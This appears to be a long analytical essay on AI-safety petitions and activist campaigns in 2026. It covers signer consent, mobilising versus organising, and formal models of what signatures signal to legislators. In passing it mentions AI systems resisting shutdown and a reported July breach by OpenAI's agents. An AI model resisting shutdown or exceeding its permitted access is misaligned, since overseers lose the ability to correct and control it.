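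A second version prints much more of the original, including the ban on superintelligence, but Ekō asks people to agree only with the milder paragraph about AI serving humanity. Visitors who disagree with the ban could still sign in good conscience, although the button under the paragraph is labelled "Sign The Declaration".

A third version uses the same paragraph and button but replaces the declaration's text with comparisons to nuclear plants, aircraft and smoke detectors. Ekō also says in this version, without giving an example, that some of the most powerful AI systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". That misstates the problem, because people usually fear that systems will resist shutdown without anyone having designed them to.

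The second and third versions offer visitors the same link to share, so Ekō may be testing different texts on different people, or may have replaced one with the other. The link has tags for the campaign, the version of the appeal and social media as the source. Such tags let an organiser count how many new signers each version brings in. Another petition, *Sign if you agree* (2026), was created on Change.org on 25 August 2026 and asks people to support the declaration's five headings in much the same words.

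### What signers consent to

Ekō's form has fields for an email address, a full name and a country, but no separate box to tick for further messages. Someone who wants only to sign has to unsubscribe afterwards. The notice about similar campaigns is beneath the button and states that people can opt out of messages or calls at any time, although the form has no field for a phone number.

Signers' details go to Ekō and the Ekō Education Fund. The form doesn't mention sharing them with the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the full text, or with any of the other endorsers. It seems the coalition behind the declaration gets a large signature count to show politicians, while Ekō gets a list of people it can later contact about quite different causes.

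Many signers probably don't mind being added to a contact list, and most people who use petition sites have learned to expect emails. But a signature on a political text reveals a political opinion, which European Union data protection law treats as sensitive. An organisation that stores such opinions needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground. An unticked consent box next to the form would show more clearly than a notice under the button what signers had agreed to, though it would also produce a shorter list.

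Irreplaceable, a new American group that campaigns for AI regulation, collects contacts through a page that looks like a poll, *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026). It reports that an unnamed Anthropic researcher, when asked whether AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, called the prospect "frighteningly real". Visitors choose a region and answer yes or no to whether this makes them more worried about where AI is heading. They can also add a comment and have their first name displayed.

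The page calls the people who answer "signers" and describes the form as a petition, though it contains no demand for them to support. It had 122 signers on 22 September 2026, towards a goal of 5,000. The ten most recent had all answered within eight minutes, so Irreplaceable had probably just emailed or advertised the link. The page doesn't give separate totals for yes and no, which would be a poor measure of public opinion anyway because people chose whether to take part and had just read an alarming quotation.

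People who fill in the form agree that they may receive "periodic updates" from Irreplaceable and can unsubscribe. The form is hosted on a shared petition platform, and its notice refers people to Irreplaceable's privacy policy without explaining what the platform itself keeps. Irreplaceable's own website is much clearer about what a contact list is for. People who sign up for text messages there consent to "voter contact, donation asks, and informational messages".

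| Form | What people put their name to | Stated use of their details | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekō, main page | The declaration, available through a link | Messages or calls about this and similar campaigns, until they opt out | Ekō and Ekō Education Fund |
| Ekō, "Reckless AI" page | A paragraph about AI that serves humanity | The same | The same |
| Irreplaceable, poll | An answer about being more worried | "Periodic updates", until they unsubscribe | Irreplaceable |
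| Irreplaceable, text sign-up | Joining a movement | Voter contact, requests for donations and information, until they reply STOP | Irreplaceable |

### When the best recruiting text is not the most useful demand

The Rules describes how organisations come to depend on the contacts from petitions to raise more funds. An organisation that depends on its contact list has a reason to publish whichever petition recruits the most people, which may not be the one whose demand would help most. A petition with a milder demand usually has fewer opponents and costs less to promote. On Civic Shout, the charity Feeding America asks visitors whether they agree that every child deserves nutritious food. Hardly anyone would disagree, so a signature provides an email address but almost no other information about the person.

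Irreplaceable asks poll respondents only about worry, but it says on its careers page that it wants federal policy that prevents the development of superintelligence posing existential risks.

A campaign that judges its advertising only by cost per contact can choose the less effective appeal. Suppose $30,000 buys either 30,000 contacts with a question about worry, at $1 each, or 10,000 contacts with an appeal to ban superintelligence, at $3 each. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second later phone a legislator, the question leads to 300 calls and the ban appeal to 400. The question would still have the lower cost per contact, and the campaign could report three times as many supporters by using it. If 2% of the first group phoned, the question would lead to 600 calls and be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the conversion rate, which neither Ekō nor Irreplaceable appears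 to have published for its AI appeals.

The groups reasonably answer that people need an easy first step and that harder requests can come later. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets this out year by year. In 2026 the group wants to bring in millions of people through anger they already feel about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and their children. A coalition would agree on a federal agenda in 2027, and supporters would press every politician to endorse it in 2028. The group then wants a new president and Congress to act in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. On this plan, a question about worry is only the first contact, so nobody should expect it to contain the whole programme.

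The plan works only if people stay on the list. With one email a week and the unsubscribe rate in the earlier example, about 78% of those who answered the poll in September 2026 would still be on it when a new president took office in January 2029. If 1% left after each email, about 29% would remain. People who joined over an electricity bill may also leave when the emails start to cover superintelligence, or stay and never act on that part of the programme.

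Using petitions to build a contact list also depends on having enough time. A group that thinks AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade can't comfortably spend most of that decade building a list. Irreplaceable has not waited. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* links to a separate petition from September 2026 that plainly demands a freeze on AI now.

Karpf's defence suggests another answer, that testing stops a group from deceiving itself about what its supporters care about. If far more people respond to electricity bills than to extinction, an organiser has learned something about the public, and a campaign that ignored it would probably stay small. But a demand's popularity with new signers is a poor guide to whether it would make AI safer. An organiser can limit this problem by choosing the demand first and testing only how to present it. Ekō could measure the effect of its milder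 wording by adding the superintelligence ban to the sentence that half its visitors are asked to sign, then comparing how many in each half sign and how many are still taking part six months later.

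## Turning signers into constituents and lasting activists

Once a campaign has a list of signers, its staff have to decide what to ask of them next. Hahrie Han, an American political scientist, distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising means asking many people for small acts and making each act as easy as possible. Organising means giving people responsibility and introducing them to one another, so that over time they want to do more and learn how. An online petition is almost purely mobilising, but the campaign can still use its list of signers for organising afterwards.

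### Mobilising and organising

In the Scholars Strategy Network interview *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han described how two environmental groups got supporters to write to newspapers. One built a template that only required supporters to enter their name, pick a local paper and click. The other asked by email who wanted to write, then paired each volunteer with someone else in the same community to write a letter together. The template probably produces more letters, but pairing helps people get to know each other, and Han thinks activists stay involved more out of commitment to each other than to the issue.

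Her best-known example is Barack Obama's presidential campaigns. Many campaigns rely on paid staff to contact voters, but Obama's staff trained volunteers to lead neighbourhood teams and held each team to its own targets. One volunteer thought of leaving when her husband had cancer, but she didn't want to let her team down, so the team moved its work to her house. Han told the political science website Good Authority that in 2012 about 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 teams, and 2.2 million people volunteered in all. The leaders gave at least ten hours a week on average, but they made up only 1.4% of the volunteers, and the campaign asked much less of most people.

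A presidential campaign also has a famous candidate and a fixed end date, which AI campaigns lack. Han studied issue groups for her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, which looks at local chapters of two national organisations, one working on health and the other on the environment. She compared pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar places with similar people, but differed widely in how many people they got involved. The most successful chapters mobilised to find people and organised to keep them. Those that only mobilised had many supporters who did little, and those that only organised had a few who did a lot. Matched pairs are better evidence than a collection of success stories, but a chapter that happens to attract keen members will also find it easier to give them responsibility, so organising may not explain all of the difference.

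Han found that even very active groups struggled to keep organising. She told Good Authority that collecting 1,000 signatures once took weeks of knocking on doors but can now be done in hours with a well-written email.

Those weeks of door-knocking may have been useful in themselves. *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014) examines the people who carried antislavery petitions from door to door in the nineteenth-century United States. Women collected at least 50% more signatures than men who carried the same petition in the same places, and some went on to sign the Seneca Falls Declaration, the women's rights manifesto of 1848. In a separate sample of activists from after the Civil War, women were four times as likely as men to have been antislavery canvassers. Women could not vote, so determined women may have canvassed and later led campaigns for the same reasons, without one causing the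 other. Even if canvassing did train them, the benefit went to the people who collected signatures, and a petition signed through a web form doesn't need canvassers.

### Experiments on personal appeals

Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, tested a small part of this theory in three field experiments. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Han worked with a healthcare reform organisation that had 3,750 members. In the first experiment, one group of members received a standard email asking them to sign a pledge. A second group's email added a paragraph thanking them for sharing their views in the past, and a third group's email repeated members' own words from an earlier survey.

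In the second experiment, the organisation emailed new members asking them to recruit three other people. Some of the emails mentioned that the recipient had just joined. In the third, callers phoned people who had been to one event and invited them to another. In some calls, they first discussed how the last event had gone and what the person had got out of it.

| Request | Response to the standard appeal | Response to the personal appeal |
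|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | 3.7% | 8.9% with a mention of past contact, 11.0% with the member's own words |
| Recruit others | Not given as a percentage | About three times the standard rate |
| Attend another event, according to Magee | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Attend another event, according to Commons Library | 12.5% | 42% |

The recruiting figures come from Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, which also gives much higher attendance than Magee does. One summary may count everyone Han assigned to a group and the other only the people callers reached. But attendance rose about eightfold by Magee's figures and a little over threefold by Commons Library's, and the different counts would fully explain that gap only if callers reached more people in one group than in the other. Either increase would be unusually large.

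The extra conversation may also be worth the callers' time. By Magee's lower percentages, 1,000 personal calls would bring roughly 96 more people to an event than 1,000 standard ones. If the extra conversation takes five minutes, each additional person would require about 50 more minutes of calling.

The experiments don't show that organising in Han's full sense works. An extra paragraph in an email only imitates a relationship, and Commons Library's reviewer worried that groups would use such methods as tricks. The people Han studied also belonged to the organisation already, and those she invited back had attended an event. Someone who signed an AI petition after watching a video has a much weaker tie to the organiser.

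An AI campaign could still copy the method if it knew something about its signers. Irreplaceable's poll about the Anthropic researcher's warning has a comment box, so staff could quote a person's comment when inviting them to a meeting. Team Human's form collects only a name, email address, country and postal code.

The content of the next message also matters. Magee describes a study by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline in which an environmental group emailed 101,451 people. Some of the emails had an extra paragraph warning that climate change would threaten the reader's food supply or health. These warnings made readers' opinions more favourable to the environment, but the food warning reduced petition signatures by 15% and the health warning reduced them by 13%. Levine and Kline think the warnings made people feel short of resources and therefore less generous. If the same happens with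 AI, emails about how superintelligence could kill the reader may persuade people but make them less likely to volunteer.

Magee also reports that Levine and Cindy Kam sent fundraising letters to 11,895 potential supporters of a healthcare charity. A paragraph about the charity's plans increased donations, but one about its past successes did not, apparently because it made people doubt that their own contribution was needed. So thanking signers for something their names have already achieved, an idea based on the experiment by Wilkins and colleagues, might work less well than telling them what the next meeting with a legislator is for.

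### How many recruits make up for displaced effort

A petition can recruit some signers and make others less active, so the two effects belong in one sum. Let *N* be the number of signers and *p* the share who would have taken some harder step anyway, such as phoning a legislator. Signing puts off a fraction *d* of those people. The campaign also moves a share *c* of all signers to take the step when they otherwise would not have. The net gain in harder acts is

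*N* × (*c* − *p* × *d*).

The part in brackets is the average change in a signer's chance of acting, which the earlier notation expressed as *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Suppose 100,000 people sign, with *p* at 2%, *d* at 10% and *c* at 2%. Without the petition, 2,000 of them would have phoned. Signing stops 200 of these calls and the campaign brings in 2,000 new ones, a net gain of 1,800. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

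The campaign breaks even when *c* equals *p* × *d*, which is 0.2% in this example, or 200 new callers. With 2,000 new callers, the gain would disappear only if signing deterred everyone who would have phoned anyway. The result is very different for an audience that is already active.

| Invented case, 100,000 signers | *p* | *d* | *c* | Net change in acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 10% | 2% | +1,800 |
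| Break-even | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Nobody newly moved to act | 2% | 10% | 0% | −200 |
| Signers who are mostly active already | 60% | 10% | 2% | −4,000 |

An organiser can't tell the net gain from the campaign's records. In the worked example, 3,800 signers phone a legislator, of whom 2,000 are new callers and 1,800 would have phoned anyway. The records would look the same if 3.8% of signers had always intended to phone and the petition had changed nothing.

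The formula also counts all acts as equal. If each of the 200 lost acts were worth ten of the new ones, there would be no net gain. That could happen if the people who were put off would have started a local group or donated a large sum, while the new recruits each made one call.

The right value of *c* depends heavily on what the organiser asks for. When Coppock and colleagues showed signers a link for tweeting about a petition, the share who tweeted about it rose from 10% to 45%, so the request prompted about 35% of them to tweet. In the Darfur group on Facebook, only 0.24% of members ever donated through the page, so joining prompted at most that share to donate there. For a list of 100,000, the first rate would mean 35,000 extra tweets and the second at most 240 extra donors. A value of 2% is optimistic for anything as demanding as regular volunteering, but the break-even point for a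 petition aimed at the general public is well below 2%.

### Team Human's postal codes

Team Human's organisers want to turn signers into constituents, people whom a particular politician represents. Their two-sentence statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The sign-up page asks for a postal code, which the organisers say they will use to send the signature to the signer's district representative. Ekō's form doesn't ask for one, so Ekō can tell a member of Congress how many Americans signed but not how many of them live in the member's district.

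If 100,000 Americans signed and were spread evenly across the country, each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives would have only about 230 of them as constituents. Many signers may live outside the United States, since the form lists more than 100 countries. Some of the creators' viewers are probably too young to vote, but the form doesn't ask for age.

The organisers promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in autumn 2026, but the page doesn't show whether they have done so or how many people have signed. One signature for every 1,000 of the creators' 300 million subscriptions would make 300,000, but the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. In the Twitter experiments by Coppock and colleagues, none of the about 7,200 followers who saw only a public tweet signed. A video from a favourite creator should do better, because it lasts longer and viewers may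 feel some attachment to the creator.

A creator's personal story may help as well. Magee describes an earlier experiment by Han, in which research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to donate to a clean water campaign. When the assistant mentioned growing up near a lake that was now endangered, 68% donated, compared with 49% after a purely factual appeal. Team Human's creators also give their own reasons for signing. But Han thinks people stay involved because of their relationships with one another, and the creators' viewers mostly don't know each other. The postal codes could help with this too, since staff could use them to invite signers from the same town to a meeting.

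### The walkout of 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable soon asked its supporters to do something harder. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. On 20 October it held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development, with rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses.

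Irreplaceable's website at first had two forms, one for signing the demand and one for joining the walkout. A later version of the page listed 22 partner organisations, up from 18, and its main buttons were for finding a nearby walkout or hosting a new one. Hosting is much closer to organising than signing is, because the event won't happen if the host doesn't turn up.

The reported turnouts were small. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City, and that students at Fordham University also walked out. Two days before a planned walkout in Boston, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported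 that organisers expected students from seven universities and colleges and a two-hour rally outside the State House.

These reports are too few to give a national total. An average of 25 to 100 people at each of the 50 places would give a total of 1,250 to 5,000, but a few large rallies could raise the total well above that. Irreplaceable's walkout page doesn't show how many people signed the demand, so the share of signers who walked out can't be calculated.

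Two dozen people is a low turnout for San Francisco, where many people who worry about superintelligence live, although the walkout took place on a working day. Some of those present were probably experienced activists rather than new recruits from a petition. One speaker, Max Blair, came from Stop the AI Race, a partner group that had called a rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference a month earlier (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

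Irreplaceable compares its October walkout with the march of 12 June 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The group's website credits that march with making Washington and Moscow step back from the brink, but the size of the crowd can't prove that. Nuclear freeze campaigners had also done a lot of local work before the march, including winning votes at New England town meetings. Irreplaceable held its walkout about two months after launching, so the low turnout doesn't show what the group could achieve after a few years of organising.

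### Volunteers who disagree about the danger

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, emphasises volunteers more than signatures. Newcomers can fill in a form on its website, join its chat server on Discord and connect with a national or local group. Volunteers hand out leaflets, contact politicians and help run protests. Those who volunteer soon meet other members and may get a task that nobody else is doing. This makes PauseAI's approach close to what Han calls organising, though on a far smaller scale than Obama's teams.

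People who meet in such groups will often disagree. In an episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), a participant in a PauseAI march expected superintelligence to kill everyone but was otherwise enthusiastic about AI, and called concern about its water use "dumb". One of the signs outside OpenAI's office that October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

In her interview, Han described research that gives some reason to think such a mixed group can last. The sociologist Ziad Munson studied front-line activists in the American anti-abortion movement and found that about 47% had supported abortion rights or had no view when they first joined. They had often joined for social reasons, such as to make friends after moving to a new town, and their beliefs changed later. Someone who attends a meeting about electricity bills might likewise come to care about superintelligence through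 the people there. But Munson studied people who had become activists, so his figure doesn't show how many others came to a few meetings, kept their old views and left.

### A march that needs 100,000 pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the risks of advanced AI for more than two decades, has taken the opposite approach to Irreplaceable's. Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Visitors to the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page on the book's website can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. They aim to give at least a month's notice, and will turn to other strategies if they never reach that number.

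They explain that marches can be powerful if they are large but "can send the wrong message if they're small". A conditional pledge also spares the individual marcher the risk of paying to attend a small march. Let *B* be the value someone places on taking part in a huge march, *K* the cost of the trip and *q* the chance that the march will be huge. If a small march is worth nothing to them, they will go to an ordinary march only when *q* × *B* is greater than *K*. With a conditional pledge, they pay nothing unless enough others join, so they need only *B* to be greater than *K*. For example, if someone values a huge march at $1,000, the trip costs $400 and they put the chance of a huge turnout at 10%, they would skip an ordinary march, because *q* × *B* is only $100, but would make the conditional pledge.

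In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don't Build It” March*, Raemon (2026), who designed the page, argued that such pledges take almost no effort to collect, and that a march of 100,000 would show politicians that worry about extinction is not fringe. The page had 711 pledges at the time, in early 2026, and Raemon hoped to pass 1,000, the point at which people might start to think the march could happen. By about May, the page showed 1,056 pledges, and 1,896 people had signed up for updates.

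That is about 1% of the target. At the pace of those few months, the rest would take more than 70 years. But MIRI had not yet promoted the march heavily, and the count predates the breach by OpenAI's agents in July and the calls for a slowdown that followed.

One reader of Raemon's post objected that a first target of 10,000 would be better, because an early success attracts more people. The reader cited the 2011 Moscow protests, where the second big rally was larger than the first. Raemon replied that the first Moscow rally had drawn at least 50,000 people, and that a march of 10,000 would take nearly as much work as one of 100,000 and would mean asking famous supporters for the same favour twice. Another reader pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike began with one girl. This example is less persuasive than it looks, because people tend to forget the solitary protests that went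 nowhere. But the rally of two dozen people outside OpenAI got news coverage, which suggests that a small protest is not always worse than none.

The wording may also keep people away. The organisers say they believe everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. One reader sympathetic to the march put the chance of that below 50%. Another had pledged despite disagreeing with the book's central claim, but thought the wording would deter others. Raemon agreed that a march of this size would probably need a broader message.

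Pledging takes about 30 seconds, so for now it takes no more effort than signing a petition. It is also unclear how many people would keep the promise. One reader said they could attend on fewer than half of all days, even with a month's notice, and Raemon expected most people who pledged to mean only that they would try. If half came, 100,000 pledges would produce a march of 50,000.

MIRI tells visitors that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count", but one more person makes hardly any difference in a crowd of 100,000. It would be more accurate to say that the march will count. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (2019) describes an experiment suggesting that people may notice this. Researchers told some canvassers for a major European party how much their fellow canvassers planned to do. Those who had underestimated this then planned to canvass less themselves, and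 did canvass less. The condition guards against this until 100,000 people have pledged, since each pledge brings the march closer. After that, each person who has pledged can reason that the march will be huge without them and stay at home.

Obama's organisers dealt with the same temptation by keeping teams small, so that work went undone if a volunteer didn't show up. March organisers could do something similar by asking people to pledge in local groups that travel together. One reader of Raemon's post suggested having smaller local pledges alongside the national one.

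### Published counts and conversion rates

An organiser can't calculate a conversion rate from the figures on the campaigns' sign-up pages, because they don't show how many of the people who took an easy step also took a harder one.

| Campaign | Easier step | Harder step |
|---|---|---|
| Team Human | Signature: no total on the sign-up page | Further actions: no total on the sign-up page |
| Irreplaceable | Freeze petition: no total on the walkout page | Walkout: about two dozen people at OpenAI and dozens at SUNY Purchase |
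| March on Washington | Request for updates: 1,896 (about May 2026) | Conditional pledge: 1,056 (about May 2026) |

The march page comes closest to showing how many people move from one level of commitment to the next. It gives one total for people who took the pledge and another for people who asked for updates. If nobody appears in both, 36% of the people who left their details chose the pledge. But they made that choice on a single visit, so the figure doesn't show how many people later increased their commitment. Nobody has yet had to travel to Washington.

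Supporters may sign but not pay, even when they have a personal interest in the outcome. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials, describes a professional organisation where founding a new section takes 200 signatures but keeping it active takes 250 dues-paying members. One section founded in 2010 had only 214 members the next year, and its presidents had to email 280 people asking them to join.

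Irreplaceable could calculate a real conversion rate because it used separate forms for its petition and its walkout. Staff could compare the email addresses on the two lists to count the signers who had also promised to walk out. If hosts took names on the day, staff could then count how many of them came.

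## What a signature tells an observer, and why further letters tell less

A list of signatures can give a politician evidence about the world, such as that AI is dangerous, or about the electorate, such as that voters will act on the issue. It can do one without the other. If 350 AI researchers sign a warning, she has some reason to worry about AI but not about her seat, because so few people spread over several countries can't decide an election. If 20,000 residents of her district sign, she has to think about her seat even if none of them knows how a language model works.

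### 300 signatures and 300 phone calls

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives signal value a number. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI matters to voters in her district, and then receives 300 signatures. An organiser with a good email list could collect that many almost anywhere, so she thinks they are 90% likely to arrive if the issue matters and 60% likely if it doesn't. Her new estimate is

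(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

Now suppose that 300 constituents each make a personal phone call instead. She thinks this is 50% likely if the issue matters, since even worried people rarely phone, but only 2% likely if it doesn't. Her estimate becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74.

These figures are invented to illustrate that the ratio between the two likelihoods matters more than the number of people. The ratio is 1.5 for the signatures (90 ÷ 60) and 25 for the calls (50 ÷ 2).

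The same figures show a risk for organisers. If they try to collect 300 signatures and fail, the legislator should lower her estimate from 10% to less than 3%, because she expected them to succeed even if few voters cared. If they fail to produce 300 calls, she should lower it only to about 5%.

A legislator may also know from polls how many people agree with a petition. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States supported the 2023 letters in a survey by the research group Rethink. If she has seen such a poll, she learns little about agreement from a petition. She still needs to know how many of those people care enough to vote on the issue, and signatures on a web form are a poor guide to that.

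### Lohmann's model of who takes part

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) examines what a politician should conclude when people choose whether to take part in political action. In the model, each person has some private information about whether a policy change would be good, and can take an action that requires time or effort, such as joining a protest. A political leader sees how many people act and then decides. Everyone is rational and self-interested, and there is a free-rider problem because people who stay at home get the same policy as those who take part.

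Susanne Lohmann showed that some people will still act, and that the leader can learn from only part of the turnout. Lohmann uses "extremists" for people whose private information doesn't affect whether they act. Some want the change so much that they always act, and others oppose it so much that they never do. Many moderates have almost no preference between the two policies, so they don't find acting worth the effort. The other moderates, whom she calls activist moderates, act only if their information favours a change. The leader subtracts the expected extremist turnout from the total and changes policy only if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

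Suppose a leader expects 5,000 people to support any measure against AI companies, and would change her mind if 2,000 others joined them. A turnout of 8,000 would be enough, but 6,000 would not, because only 1,000 of them would be people she didn't expect. The 5,000 she expected have no influence, except that their absence would have surprised her.

This explains why some names on an AI letter are more informative than others. A campaigner who has warned about extinction for twenty years would sign almost any text on the subject, so an informed observer learns nothing new from his signature. Hinton's signature in 2023 was more informative because he had spent his career developing the technology.

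Signing a web form takes almost no effort, unlike joining the protests Lohmann studied. Moderates who would never travel to a march may spend a minute on a form, and the leader then gets some information that would otherwise be missing. But a form also makes signing easier for people who would sign regardless, and the leader can't tell the two groups apart.

Voters can also be observers. In Lohmann's companion paper, *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, voters take the leader's role. They see how many people act before an election and then decide whether to keep the incumbent. A petition that no legislator reads could still influence legislators through voters who hear about it.

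### When a petition can't inform a policymaker

In Lohmann's model, a leader can learn something from a large enough crowd. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) also assumes that useful information is scattered among citizens, but proves a more pessimistic result. If each citizen's own information is too imprecise, the policymaker learns nothing from a petition or protest, however many informed citizens there are and even if they want nearly the same thing as she does.

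*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains that petitions can fail because a policymaker can't bind herself to a rule such as changing policy at 10,000 signatures. An election has a rule like that, but a petition works only if the number of signatures convinces her. If a citizen's own information is reassuring, his signature makes a difference only when the total is just short of convincing a reluctant policymaker. In that case many other people must be worried, which should worry him too, so he may sign in spite of what he knows. When everyone reasons like this, they all sign regardless of their information, so the policymaker learns nothing from the signatures and rightly ignores them.

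A small example shows how precise people's information has to be. Suppose a legislator will act only if she is 90% sure that AI is dangerous (odds of 9 to 1), while citizens want her to act at 50%. One more signature would bring her to exactly 9 to 1. If people's judgments are right 60% of the time, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) for each signature. The last citizen's own judgment was reassuring, so he divides 9 by 1.5 once to remove the effect of his signature and again to account for what he actually judged. That leaves odds of 4 to 1, so he still thinks AI is probably dangerous, and he signs.

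If judgments were right 90% of the time, the factor would be 9 and his odds would be 9 ÷ 9², or 1 to 9. He would not sign, so other people's signatures would be informative. The dividing line in this example is an accuracy of 75%, where the factor is 3.

Few people make such calculations when they fill in a petition form. In laboratory and online experiments, Battaglini and colleagues found that participants playing citizens revealed more of what they knew than the theory predicts. But when citizens' and policymakers' preferences conflicted more strongly, protests became less informative and policymakers gave them less attention, as the theory predicts.

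Applied to AI, the result means that even a very long list that anyone can sign is poor evidence of danger, because most signers have no technical information of their own. A petition is better suited to showing that voters care about the issue, because people know how they intend to vote. But signers gain influence by exaggerating how much the issue matters to them.

Battaglini and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Policymakers learned more when citizens shared their information in groups before deciding whether to protest. A group acts like one well-informed person rather than several badly informed ones. If each member is independently right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75% of the time, which would just reach the dividing line in the example. Signatures from engineers who argue about AI with each other before deciding whether to sign may therefore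 be more informative than signatures from the same number of strangers, provided that the engineers don't simply copy one another.

*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) adds participation costs to Battaglini's model, along with a random number of activists who turn up whatever they know. How informative turnout is depends on how much larger it would be if the policy were justified, compared with how much it varies at random. Suppose a petition would get 12,000 signatures if AI were dangerous and 10,000 if it weren't, but its total typically varies by 5,000 depending on whether someone famous shares it. The difference of 2,000 would be very hard to detect. A march that would draw 3,000 people if AI were dangerous and 1,000 if it weren't, with a typical variation of 500, would be far more informative despite being smaller.

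They also found that participation can be more credible when it takes effort, especially when the policymaker's preferences are far from the citizens'. But in their model, if people have good information and the policymaker wants much the same as they do, she can learn everything they know even when participating requires almost no effort. A short expert statement addressed to a sympathetic science minister comes much closer to those conditions than a mass petition to a hostile legislature.

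### Why the thousandth name adds so little

Even honest and well-informed signers add less and less when they share the same sources. Suppose each signer's estimate of the danger equals the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance σ², and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*.

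If the signers were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ *n*. Comparing the two expressions shows that *n* correlated signers have the same weight as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1 ÷ *r* and never exceeds it.

| Number of signers | Independent equivalent if *r* = 0.01 | If *r* = 0.05 | If *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 350, as on the extinction statement | 78 | 19 | 4.9 |
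| 134,015, as on the Statement on Superintelligence | 99.9 | 20 | 5 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Nobody has measured *r* for people who sign letters about AI. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because many signers have read the same books and papers, and the experts among them often know each other. If the correlation is only 0.05, the first 350 signers provide 95% of the evidence that any number of similar people could.

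Suppose 1,000 people sign a second letter, including 300 who signed the first. Those 300 add nothing, since the observer already knew what they thought. The other 700 bring the number of different signers to 1,050, but at a correlation of 0.05 the equivalent number of independent signers rises only from 19.0 to 19.6. If the 1,000 came from a different profession or country, and their errors were unrelated to the first group's, they would add another 19.6 and roughly double the evidence. An organiser who wants to persuade people that the danger is real should therefore look first for new kinds of signers.

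The formula treats each signature as a full statement of the signer's estimate, but a real signature shows only that the signer was willing to accept a text. A repeat signer can also provide new information if the later text contains a stronger demand, as Hinton did by signing the call for a prohibition in 2025.

The formula also doesn't apply in the same way to the message about the electorate. A politician who wants to know how many votes she might lose can count the angry constituents, because the ten-thousandth has as many votes as the first. The formula becomes relevant if she treats the signers as a sample and tries to infer what everyone else in her district thinks.

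### AI letters from 2023 to 2026

If observers learn less from later letters, the effect should be visible by now, because there have been many. No one appears to keep a complete list. Besides the campaigns already described, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in June 2024 for the right to warn the public about risks. That September, more than 100 current and former AI company employees supported a California safety bill. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross.

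| Year | Calls for caution or limits | Rival texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter; extinction statement | British Computer Society letter; Mozilla's statement on openness |
| 2024 | Right to warn; employees' support for the California bill | |
| 2025 | Red lines; Statement on Superintelligence | |
| 2026 | Google and OpenAI employees on military use; Pro-Human AI Declaration; Pacing the Frontier; letter to Senate leaders; Irreplaceable's freeze petition; Team Human | Letter on open-weights models |

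That makes two calls for caution a year until 2025 and six in 2026. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because small letters from earlier years are easier to overlook.

No one seems to have published a count of how many people signed more than one of these statements, but the totals limit how large the overlap can be. Surviving copies of the pause letter's page show at most about 34,000 names. Even if all of those people also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, about three-quarters of its 134,015 signers would not have signed the pause letter. The extinction statement had about 350 signers at its release, who could be at most 31% of the 1,134 people who signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. The true overlap must be much smaller, since many of the 350 were academics.

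Most names on the later lists were therefore new, though a few famous ones, such as Bengio's, recur. That counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that the same people sign everything. But the new signers may not have had new information. If someone learned about superintelligence from Bengio's warnings, an observer learns little more from their signature than from Bengio's own.

It is also hard to tell whether newspapers have lost interest without a count of articles about each letter. Bloomberg reported on Pacing the Frontier, and Reuters, NBC News, CNN and *Fortune* followed within about a day. But OpenAI had disclosed the breach by its own agents a week earlier, so the letter would have been news even if editors were tired of letters.

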